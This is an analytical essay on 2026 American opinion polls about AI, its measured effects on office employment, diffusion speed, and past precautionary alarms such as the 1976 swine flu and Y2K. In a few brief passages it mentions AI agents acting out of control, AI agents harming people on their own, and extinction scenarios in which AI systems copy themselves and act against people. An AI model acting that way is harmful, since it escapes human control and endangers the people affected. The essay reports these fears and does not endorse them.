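Experience with AI doesn't seem to reassure people. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis) found, in four waves of Gallup data from 2023 to early 2026, that workers who use AI at least several times a week are more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as those who use it a few times a month or a few times a year. That fits Loeber's and Shumer's view that people are calm because they haven't seen what the tools can do. But programmers and others in exposed jobs use AI most and have more to fear, which could also explain the result. The paper found no such increase in anxiety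 among employees with well-organised management, so people's fear also depends on their employer.

Some young people may overestimate AI's effect on jobs rather than deny it. In a poll by Axios and Generation Lab, 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that research finds such losses are much rarer than people think, so some respondents may have blamed AI for ordinary layoffs.

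### Fear of catastrophe

Shumer mainly warns about job losses, and Control AI about extinction. A person could easily fear one and not the other, so it matters which one a poll covers.

In late September, Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is probably right, but the risk they have in mind may be tiny, because the question was about something that "could potentially" happen. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could honestly answer "somewhat concerned" or "very concerned".

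In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans did worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

Opinions about AI differ by party, though less than opinions about the coronavirus did in March 2020. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. The gap is wider on questions about danger and speed. In September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly.

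The biggest difference from February 2020 is trust. Back then, most Americans trusted the government to handle an outbreak, which gave them a reason to stay calm. Most lack that reason with AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In an AP-NORC poll, only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI. In a February and March survey of 1,330 citizens by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

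### The public and the experts

Pew surveyed about 1,000 AI experts in 2024, asking many of the same questions it asked the public, and published the comparison in April 2025 as *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. The experts were much more optimistic. 39% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 64% of the public. 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 17% of the public.

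The public expects slower AI progress than experts do, and worse results from it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the public's median date for AI reaching an eight-hour time horizon was seven years later than the experts'.

The public expects slower AI progress than the experts do, yet worries more. This fits poorly with the February 2020 comparison, which needs a public that is calmer than the people who know most. It also fits poorly with the reason given in premise 3, because if people worried too little as a result of underestimating growth, those who expected the slowest progress should worry least. Many people have also noticed that they guessed too low. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found in March that a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

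The experts may still be wrong about jobs. Pew found them through AI conferences, so most presumably earn their living from the technology. People who build AI models also have no special knowledge of how employers will use them. Pew surveyed the experts before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, and the mean was 16%. Pollsters seldom ask the public for a probability, so there is no good way to tell whether researchers or the public are more afraid of such an outcome.

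### Where AI ranks among people's priorities

Survey respondents can say they are worried about as many issues as they like. Salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among those people say matter most to them, is a stricter test of concern, and AI ranks very low.

Every month Gallup asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. In July 2026, under 0.5% of the 1,200 adults surveyed named the "advancement of computers/technology" (Gallup, 2026). It had reached 1% once that year, in April. People worried about AI taking jobs might have said "jobs" instead, but only 1% named unemployment or jobs. Bad government and poor leadership came first with 28%, followed by immigration with 12%.

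Pew asked voters the same month which one issue they most wanted to hear candidates for Congress discuss. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% named an economic issue, and AI isn't among the answers given by at least 4% of voters.

Almost no voters bring up AI themselves, but perhaps a third consider it important when a pollster reads it out in a list of issues. In October, 35% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Far more chose the economy (85%) or the war with Iran (64%).

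A low rank in an open-ended question doesn't prove indifference, though. Abortion and the environment each got 1% in Gallup's July survey, even though Americans clearly have feelings about abortion. The question allows few answers, and high prices or a war usually account for most of them.

Priorities can also change very quickly. The same Gallup document reports that 61% of Americans said the economy was getting better in the first half of February 2020, but only 22% said so in the first half of April. The February figure would have been a very poor guide to how much Americans would care about the economy that spring. AI's current rank won't be much of a guide either if large numbers of people lose their jobs to it. But this also means that the low rank can't show that people are failing to see something coming, because they may just be putting more immediate concerns first, such as this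 month's bills.

### The 2026 elections

The evidence is mixed on whether Americans voted on AI in the midterm elections on 3 November. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was the bottom option in its post-election poll, at 1% "of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But a majority told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue for them, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

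Both findings can be true if Cygnal's voters had to pick what mattered most and those in the exit poll could call several issues important. The two groups were also answering questions about different things. A data centre is a large building that uses a lot of electricity, and someone can object to having one nearby without any opinion about time horizons.

In Quinnipiac's September poll of 1,202 adults, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one, according to EconoTimes. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI faces a test of public acceptance when it takes up a physical location. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also found large majorities of voters against data centres. Mills reports that 41 places voted on local data centre measures, and opponents of development won in 40 of them.

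AI's effect on the races for Congress, which the Democrats won, is harder to determine. The AI industry had funded super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In the South Carolina race, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements calling Senator Graham "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping the Democrats.

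Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next day were boosters. That figure means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. Republicans in Congress favour data centres much more than Democrats do, so in a bad year for Republicans most of the losers would be boosters even if no voter had heard of AI. A fair test would compare boosters with other Republicans in equally close districts. The advertisements against Graham were also about the cost of living and her closeness to the president, so her defeat isn't clear evidence of a vote against data centres either.

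Voters who wanted to vote on AI also found that neither party offered them much. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI, the highest figure for any of 12 policy areas. The next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit. In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought AI or data centres would be among voters' top three issues.

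Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the event Mills covered that voters felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, added that AI executives' own warnings had fed people's fears, on top of an old distrust of technology companies. If so, the public has listened to the warnings but dislikes the people giving them.

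### Slowing down or stopping

Large majorities want AI companies to slow down, but the share who want them to stop depends heavily on the options a poll offers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved such AI safe. In September 2026, after warnings about AI agents acting out of control had started a public argument about safety and the race with China, Quinnipiac gave people four choices, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

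The campaign group's figure probably includes many people who would have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered alongside the pause. That month, CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. People agreed more about rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

These preferences are strong for a public said to be paying little attention, but they are untested, because respondents give up nothing by choosing "slow down". A pollster could ask how much more people would pay for electricity or medicine, or how far behind China they would accept their country being, in return for slower progress.

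### What people have changed

In February 2020 pollsters could ask who had changed travel plans or bought a mask. A similar question about AI would need a list of sensible precautions, and people don't agree on one. Shumer advised using AI tools every day and saving money.

Most workers were not following the first part when he gave it. In Gallup's February survey, about three in ten used AI at work at least a few times a week, two in ten used it less often, and half used it once a year at most. O'Brien and Sanders report that among those who had AI tools at work but didn't use them, the most common reason, at 46%, was that they preferred to keep working the way they did. About four in ten objected on ethical grounds, and similar numbers were concerned about privacy or didn't believe AI could help with their work. About a quarter had tried it and didn't find it useful. Few of these answers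 sound like fear of finding out. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that more Americans are using chatbots even as their opinion of AI gets worse.

There is much less evidence about saving and retraining. O'Brien and Sanders interviewed Scott Segal, a social worker in Virginia who expects AI to replace him. He plans to start a business escorting patients between medical appointments, and has been asking chatbots how to save for retirement. This is what Shumer recommends, but one case is weak evidence of what other workers are doing, since a journalist looking for a worker with a plan can usually find one.

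Other people have reacted in ways Shumer didn't suggest. In March, protesters marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to demand a pause. In May, students at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, when he talked about AI at their graduation.

### Can information change people's minds?

If people are calm because they lack information, giving them some should change their answers. The physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, tried something close to this at a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising the usual objections. The audience answered the same anonymous questions before and after.

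Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved only from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience didn't change their answer.

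The effect depended on what people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. The upward shift among the newcomers is clear, but two people are too few to prove anything about experts.

The public might not react the same way. These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they started with an average estimate three times that of the AI researchers in 2023. There was no control group, and some may have raised their answers because they had just listened to the speaker for an hour. They also heard an argument that AI is dangerous, which is different from evidence that it is improving quickly. A researcher could test premise 3 by showing METR's measurements to a random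 half of a representative sample, then asking everyone a few months later what they thought about AI and what they had done about it.

### Is this denial?

Literal denial, one of Cohen's three kinds, is rare in these polls. Only one in ten respondents told Pew that AI wouldn't make much difference to jobs. The closest result to literal denial comes from the survey by Gallup and Bentley University. In 2026, Americans still thought AI did worse than people at every task Gallup had also asked about in 2023, including driving a car and giving medical advice. Some of these judgments may be out of date, but it is consistent to think that AI is worse than people today and will take their jobs anyway. One woman who had lost her job writing advocacy letters told Reuters that AI was taking over because people care less and less about quality.

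Many more people fear for jobs in general than for their own, and interpretive denial might explain the gap. But most workers could be right to think their own jobs are safe even if many jobs are lost, and the workers who use AI most are the most afraid. Showing that the rest are in denial would require comparing workers' fears with the actual exposure of their occupations and finding a group that is in danger but doesn't believe it.

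That leaves implicatory denial, or failing to act on what one accepts. It partly describes the public, since 73% are concerned about human survival, yet almost nobody calls AI the country's most important problem. But Cohen judges people less harshly when they can't do much, and most Americans have no party they agree with on AI and no influence over what OpenAI trains next. When they could vote directly on something connected with AI, a data centre in their own town, they did act, though many may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

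## How the effects of AI arrive, compared with an epidemic

Whether Americans are wrong to rank AI below this month's bills depends on how soon AI will affect them and how many it will affect. Premise 4 of the February 2020 comparison is that AI's effects will reach nearly everyone suddenly, as COVID-19's did. The measurable changes in work attributed to AI have so far been small, gradual and mostly in office jobs, and economists disagree about how much of the change AI has caused.

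### Catching a virus and adopting a technology

A virus can spread without anyone making a decision. People with COVID-19 infected others by breathing near them, sometimes before they felt ill. AI, by contrast, changes an accountant's job only after someone buys it, connects it to the clients' files, checks its work and decides who is responsible for its mistakes. Any of the people involved can refuse or delay.

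Technologies do spread by a kind of contagion, because people copy each other. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass described this with a formula that forecasters still use:

new adopters per year = (p + q × N/K) × (K − N)

N is the number of adopters so far and K the number who will eventually adopt. The rate at which people adopt without copying anyone is p, and q measures how strongly they copy. If p is zero, the formula becomes the logistic curve for the imaginary town, with q as the growth rate. A 1990 review by Sultan, Farley and Lehmann found average values of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. At those values, a product reaches 10% of its eventual users after a little over two years, 50% after six and a half, and 90% after nearly twelve. If AI spread three times as fast, it would still take more than two years to reach half of its eventual users, whereas the virus reached half of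 the town in 40 days.

Chilson and Frazier object to the comparison mainly because people choose to use AI for their own purposes. They mention a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's fatal illness and correspond with experts. They also mention a journalist who saves hours on newsletters and video editing, and uses that time for investigations. They see AI as an opportunity, not an epidemic to "hunker down and wait out", and they think frightening people will make them miss it.

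People who avoided the virus bore only the burden of the precautions, while people who avoid AI also give up whatever it could have done for them. These benefits also make AI's spread harder to slow. The epidemic slowed partly because people stayed at home to avoid the virus, but few people will go to that trouble to avoid a tool that saves them hours of work.

Chilson and Frazier's point about choice fits a self-employed journalist better than an employee. A customer service agent has no say in whether the company buys a chatbot. The company may also feel forced to buy one if a competitor has done so and cut its prices. An illustrator can refuse to use AI and still lose clients who use it. In this respect AI does resemble an infectious disease, since other people's decisions put a person at risk. Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee in June that the workers AI is most likely to replace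 are not the ones who gain from using it.

### Who is exposed

The day after Shumer posted his essay, Coogan considered in *AI Is Not Covid* how a warning about programming tools would help his friends outside the technology industry. One friend, a surgeon, might get a better deal on his booking software, but his patients still want him to operate. Another friend is a teacher. Better video feeds may distract his pupils more, but their parents aren't ready to leave them with a robot. Anyone could catch COVID-19, so it made sense to warn everyone. Coogan thought that people whose work is far removed from software had no reason to change course drastically in February 2026, and that bottlenecks would give them time to adjust.

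The effects of COVID-19 were also uneven, since it was far more likely to kill old people than young ones. But young people could pass it on, and governments closed schools and restaurants for everybody. AI's ability to program doesn't force surgeons to change their lives in a comparable way.

A comment under Coogan's article calls AI "reverse COVID", because people with hands-on, face-to-face jobs have the least to worry about. That matches the labour market fairly well. In spring 2020 waiters and shop assistants lost their jobs while office workers worked from home. In September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Americans without college degrees had one of their best job markets in years, according to headlines listed in Burning Glass Institute's *In the news*.

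Coogan's argument is weaker over a longer period, because the surgeon and the teacher depend on other people's jobs. Many American patients get their health insurance through an employer, and most teachers are paid from taxes. If a large share of office workers lost their jobs, hospitals and schools would soon have less money. Some of those workers would also retrain as nurses or electricians and compete with people already in those jobs. The surgeon would probably see trouble in other people's work before it reached his own, which would give him more warning than the few weeks he had in 2020.

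The decline of American manufacturing shows that such a loss can be both lasting and local. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that manufacturing had 3 million (18%) fewer jobs in 2006 than in 2000 and never came close to recovering. Yet average unemployment in 2006 was only 4.6%, and the country had millions more jobs than before the 2001 recession. Someone who looked only at these national figures could have missed the disaster in factory towns.

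### How fast organisations change

Weeks, who works in AI communications at the insurer Manulife, thinks Shumer expects change far too soon. COVID-19 forced every country to respond at once, she writes, whereas AI spreads only as fast as large organisations can adopt it. Morgan Stanley, for example, began testing an AI assistant for its financial advisers in 2021 and finished introducing it in 2023. She also cites a PwC survey of chief executives in which 56% of companies that had invested in AI saw no return and only 12% had both higher revenue and lower costs.

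The Morgan Stanley example is weaker than it looks because the assistant used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the bank spent most of those two years without the model it ended up using. Weeks's own timetable, which she credits to the OECD, is also closer to Shumer's than her tone suggests. It gives software, customer service and marketing 12 to 24 months, finance, law and consulting three to five years, and healthcare, education and skilled trades five to ten years or more. Shumer's "one to five years" covers everything except the last group. They disagree mostly about whether AI will by then do the whole job, as Shumer expects, or parts of it while a person takes responsibility for the result, as Weeks expects.

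The best-known case for slow diffusion (the spread of a technology into actual use) is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building products and getting those products adopted, and argue that adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and institutions change. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing the steam engine with an electric motor until they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building and the work around this, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and regulators want evidence first.

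One reply is that software spreads faster than motors. Fruits and Stout (2026) note in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 reported using AI by late 2024, ahead of personal computers and the internet at comparable stages. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that the 40% includes people who hardly use AI, and that the researchers behind the figure estimated that workers used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. By 2026, use was still light at most companies. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and described adoption as widespread but shallow.

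A better reply is that companies may need to reorganize less for AI than they did for electricity. If AI can use the same screens, files and instructions as an employee, a company can give it work without rebuilding anything, as it would with a temporary worker. The forty years would then be a poor guide. But this holds only if AI is about as dependable as an employee, and none of the models that Epoch AI tried on its own staff's work met that standard. The gap that Naam found between test tasks and real ones also suggests that AI is not yet that dependable. For now, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument, but that could change within a few model releases, because it depends on the capabilities that are improving fastest.

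Shumer and Altman both give the other common reply, that AI capabilities arrive before their effects show. This is plausible, but the delay with COVID-19 was only weeks, so anyone who claimed that an invisible outbreak was under way was soon proved right or wrong. Someone who makes the same claim about AI without saying how long the delay is can repeat it for years without being proved wrong.

### The missing office jobs

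The strongest evidence that AI is already affecting employment came in November 2026 from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the two groups' estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. That is about 31.9 million jobs instead of 33.4 million, or 4% to 5% fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

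The researchers wrote that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon describes how a manager decides not to replace someone who has left and makes the same decision in each of the next two quarters, without any of it appearing in layoff statistics. This is much harder to see than an epidemic, in which patients know they are ill and hospitals count them. A graduate who doesn't get an interview can't tell whether the company gave the work to an AI model, hired someone else or dropped the post to save money.

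The size of the gap depends on which trend researchers extend. Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, estimates about 3 million for a similar group of industries, and Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) gives 2.3 million based on hiring patterns from 2010 to 2019. Those years were one long recovery, while the 2005 to 2019 period behind the 1.5 million figure includes the financial crisis, which probably accounts for much of the difference between the two. Because the methods differ, comparing the three figures can't show whether the gap is growing faster.

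AI can't have started the decline, because GPT-4 was only a month old in April 2023 and hardly any company could have replaced staff with it by then. In Axios's view, companies first corrected their pandemic over-hiring, and automation came later. The November report also lists that correction and higher interest rates, alongside AI, as possible causes.

Its figures on job advertisements are more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Interest rates alone would not obviously produce this pattern, although they might if the industries that use AI most, such as technology, are also the ones that higher rates hurt most.

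Economists argue most about young graduates. Axios reports that unemployment among college graduates under 29 has averaged 3.7% since 2022, compared with 3.1% before the pandemic. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, reports evidence of some effect of AI on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims about harm to particular groups premature. Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026) describes two papers that attribute young graduates' difficulties to remote work instead. One of them warns that the economy is losing its supply of future experienced workers.

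Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at young people in jobs that AI can largely do but that employers still want done on site. If their prospects are as poor as those of young remote workers in similar occupations, remote work is probably not the main cause.

AI might also reduce pay before it reduces employment. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, and compared 321 occupations before and after 2023. Real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the occupations with the most AI use, relative to the others, with no detectable effect on the number of jobs. They conclude that employers are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. But the effect was largest for service workers and the lowest-paid quarter, and absent among top earners, which is odd if AI is the cause, because it mainly does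 office work. Low-paid workers had unusually large raises just after the pandemic, so part of the measured effect may be the end of those raises.

### The latest official figures

When Shumer's essay appeared, the labour market looked healthy. Coogan noted that employers had just reported 130,000 new jobs in a month, twice what economists expected. A week later, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech that the market was stabilising after a slow summer (*What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, 2026).

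US job growth had weakened by the end of the year. On 4 December the government reported that the country had lost 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). It also cut its earlier figures for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs. Before that revision, employers had added 885,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*. The revision lowers that gain to about 807,000, or 67,000 a month.

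Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0%, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. Rainey quotes two economists who disagree about the report. Carl Weinberg called it "awesomely strong", arguing that employers want more workers than they can find. Heather Long called it "shockingly weak", saying that companies are neither hiring nor firing. The wage figures support Long's view, because wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, and employers desperate for workers would normally have to pay them more.

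AI appears to have caused few of November's job losses. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses cut 31,000 jobs, transport and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown in hiring to interest rates and inflation. Long's description does fit the Burning Glass account of office jobs, since both involve companies that stop hiring without dismissing anyone, but that pattern could also have many other causes.

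AI has also created jobs, which can hide job losses in the totals. Rainey credits spending on AI with helping manufacturing, which added 13,000 jobs in November. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the effects of data centre construction and the accompanying rise in share prices. It estimates that together they raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly half a million people. The effect is small for the size of the boom because companies import most of the equipment. If AI had put half a million office workers out of work over the same period, the unemployment rate would have stayed about the same.

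If AI were replacing labour on a large scale, companies would be producing much more per hour worked. Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, believes AI is beginning to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues point out that productivity growth picked up before AI could have caused it. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, executives thought AI had raised their companies' productivity by more than their own figures showed. Satisfied users, such as the law partner Shumer describes, may therefore overestimate what AI does for a whole firm.

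Carollo and colleagues, economists with no AI product to sell, also forecast that most of the transition is probably still ahead. If so, small effects in 2026 are poor evidence that the effects will still be small in 2030.

### Shumer's claims about work, ten months later

People can now begin to check several of Shumer's claims. His forecast of one to five years for law, finance and other professions hasn't failed, because the earliest date it allows is February 2027. Apart from entry-level job advertisements, the employment figures so far give it little support.

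He borrowed Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs will go within five years. At a steady rate, that means losing about 13% a year. The share of entry-level advertisements has fallen by less than that, 3% to 8%, even though companies can cut advertisements much faster than jobs. At a steady rate, then, losses are behind Amodei's forecast. But if losses grow exponentially, they should look small at this stage. For example, if AI has caused the whole shortfall of about 4.5% in white-collar jobs and the shortfall doubles every year, it would pass half after three and a half years. There is no sign of such doubling in the data, but one estimate from one month can't rule it out.

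Shumer also told readers that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it will almost certainly do it near perfectly in six months. METR's formula can be used to test this roughly. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model he recommended, METR estimated time horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and an hour at 80%, which makes β about 0.56. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows a little over threefold in six months. On a task at which the model succeeded half the time in February, the chance of success would then rise from 50% to about 66%, and reaching 95% would take more than two years. AI will improve faster on some tasks, and β may change from one model to the next, but METR's trend doesn't support near perfection in six months even at its fastest.

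An AI assistant that succeeds two times in three is useful to someone who can check its work. Employers may then need fewer human assistants, but they still need the person who checks. Hiring of beginners would slow while experienced staff kept their jobs, which is roughly the pattern the Burning Glass Institute describes.

His claim that AI could be capable of "massive disruption" by the end of 2026 is harder to judge because he doesn't define the phrase. Models can now finish programming tasks that take a person a week, which is much more than most of his critics expected. If he means that companies could already run without most of their office staff, the evidence from real workplaces is against it.

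### Was there an 11 March in 2026?

WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March 2020. American schools were closing within days, and US employers cut about 20 million jobs in April alone, so people who had ignored the virus could no longer do so.

On the evidence of 2026, AI has had no equivalent of the three weeks of the epidemic in which, in Shumer's words, "the entire world changed." Several events that year alarmed people who follow AI, but most people went to work as usual the morning after each one. Shumer says software companies lost about a trillion dollars in market value in one week around the time of his essay. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which Carollo and colleagues mention as an example of AI speeding up research. In November, METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to move their predicted dates earlier.

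A day like that may never come, because AI's effects depend on many thousands of separate decisions by employers, and these seldom fall in the same week. The most likely exception is a recession. American manufacturing had been under pressure from imports and offshoring for some time before the 2001 recession, when factory employment plunged. AI could follow the same pattern. Companies that now leave jobs unfilled as people leave could dismiss workers in a recession, making in a few months the cuts they would otherwise have spread over several years. The effects would then be sudden even though the technology had spread slowly. Furman's simulation suggests that the end of the data-centre boom and the loss of the AI stock gains would not by themselves cause a recession, but would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year. He warns that this is only one model.

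### Cyberattacks and other harms

People who defend premise 4 usually talk about jobs, but some other harms from AI would behave much more like an epidemic. A hospital can refuse to buy AI and still lose its patient records to an attacker who uses AI. Slow purchasing delays AI's effects on employment, but it makes this danger worse because it also delays repairs to old software. One organisation's precautions also protect others, since attackers often use one company's computers to get into another's.

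Computer worms are programs that spread by contagion, copying themselves from machine to machine. A 2003 analysis by David Moore and colleagues found that the Slammer worm, which appeared that January, initially doubled its number of infected machines about every 8.5 seconds and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier. As in February 2020, though on a smaller scale, the danger was known and an easy precaution was available, but many people had not taken it.

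Slammer didn't need AI, however, and most attacks don't copy themselves, so one victim doesn't automatically produce more. AI can help an attacker break into companies one by one faster and more cheaply, but the number of victims still grows with the number of attackers and the hours their tools run. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first. Whether they gain more than attackers do depends largely on how quickly they install available fixes. A fix for the flaw that Slammer used had been available for six months, but the owners of the infected machines hadn't installed it.

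AI that helped someone make a dangerous virus would fit the comparison best, because the result could be an actual epidemic. The comparison also fits some of the scenarios behind the warnings of extinction, in which AI systems copy themselves and act against people who never agreed to use them. These harms would not depend on employers adopting AI, so evidence of slow diffusion in offices does little to rule them out, and employment figures can't show how likely they are.

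## When to act on a warning that may be wrong

People have to decide what to do about AI without knowing how likely the worst harms are. Premise 5 of the February 2020 comparison is that acting early is worthwhile, even if the warning may turn out to be wrong. February 2020 is a favorable example for this premise because people remember it as the time when the alarm was right. Serious people have also raised other alarms that turned out differently.

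### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976, laboratories found a new influenza virus in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic and had spread from person to person, infecting more than 200 recruits. David Sencer, then the CDC's director, and Donald Millar, who worked on the vaccination programme, describe the response in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). Sencer proposed vaccinating the whole population, arguing in a memo that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford agreed, and the programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks.

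The pandemic never came, but doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people. According to the Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Guillain-Barré Syndrome?*, vaccinated adults were 9.5 times as likely to develop it as other adults. The CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines* puts the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* gives the number vaccinated as 45 million, which would mean about 450 extra cases. Relias Media's *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* mentions 25 reported deaths. Officials suspended the campaign on 16 December, and a new health secretary dismissed Sencer.

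Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar still thought it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They were defending their own decision, but they conceded that it deserved serious debate.

### Swine flu in 2009 and the millennium bug

The next swine flu alarm, in 2009, was partly right. The virus did cause a pandemic, but not another 1918, as some people had feared. The United States had about 61 million cases and 12,470 deaths, according to Medical Xpress (2013). That is about one death for every 4,900 cases. The New Atlantis' *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* (2011) notes that the death toll was far lower than in earlier flu pandemics. The vaccine was also much safer than the one from 1976. It caused about 1.6 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million people, or about 37 among the 23 million Americans whose records researchers searched.

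The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is still in dispute. Many programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"* puts worldwide spending on the problem at $500–600 billion. Newsday gives about $100 billion for the United States, while the economist John Quiggin, in *Y2K*, puts it at hundreds of billions. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

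Quiggin argued beforehand that most organisations should just fix faults as they appeared. He points out that schools, small businesses and whole countries that had done almost nothing also came through without serious trouble. The Conversation replies that software companies had sent out repairs worldwide, so the people who prepared also protected those who hadn't. Both explanations fit a quiet New Year's Day, and Quiggin says hardly anyone has seriously studied the costs and benefits.

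The spending probably included both necessary repairs and waste. One of Quiggin's readers, who worked on software for medical laboratories, recalls finding faults that would have affected a company serving millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin sat on the board of a government body that mainly wrote reports, and its instructions even included checking the microwave ovens.

### When a precaution works

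When a precaution succeeds, the warning that prompted it looks like a false alarm. If engineers repair every dangerous program in time, nothing goes wrong on 1 January, just as nothing would have gone wrong if the programs had been harmless. People who gave a mistaken warning can therefore claim that it prevented a disaster.

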